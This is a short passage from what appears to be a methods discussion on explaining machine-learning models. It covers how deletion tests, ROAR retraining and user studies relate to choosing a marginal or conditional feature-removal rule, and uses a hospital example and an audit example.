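A deletion test measures how quickly removing features in a given order changes a model's output under a stated rule, which is useful to someone who plans to remove features that way. A hospital that wants to stop paying for some measurements but keep its model, filling the blanks with averages, should test rankings with averages. If it would train a new model instead, ROAR is closer to what it needs. Neither result shows which rule the hospital should use to explain its current model. Artificial data with a known answer can't show this either if the answer depends on a chosen definition, as it did when Janzing and colleagues took the marginal score in a linear model as the true contribution.

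User studies can compare removal rules for a particular task, but in the audit the task was to judge the case with the model's score already on the screen. Participants could instead predict how the score would change if somebody overwrote one field, which should favour marginal removal. They could also predict a new applicant's score from a few known facts, which should favour conditional removal.
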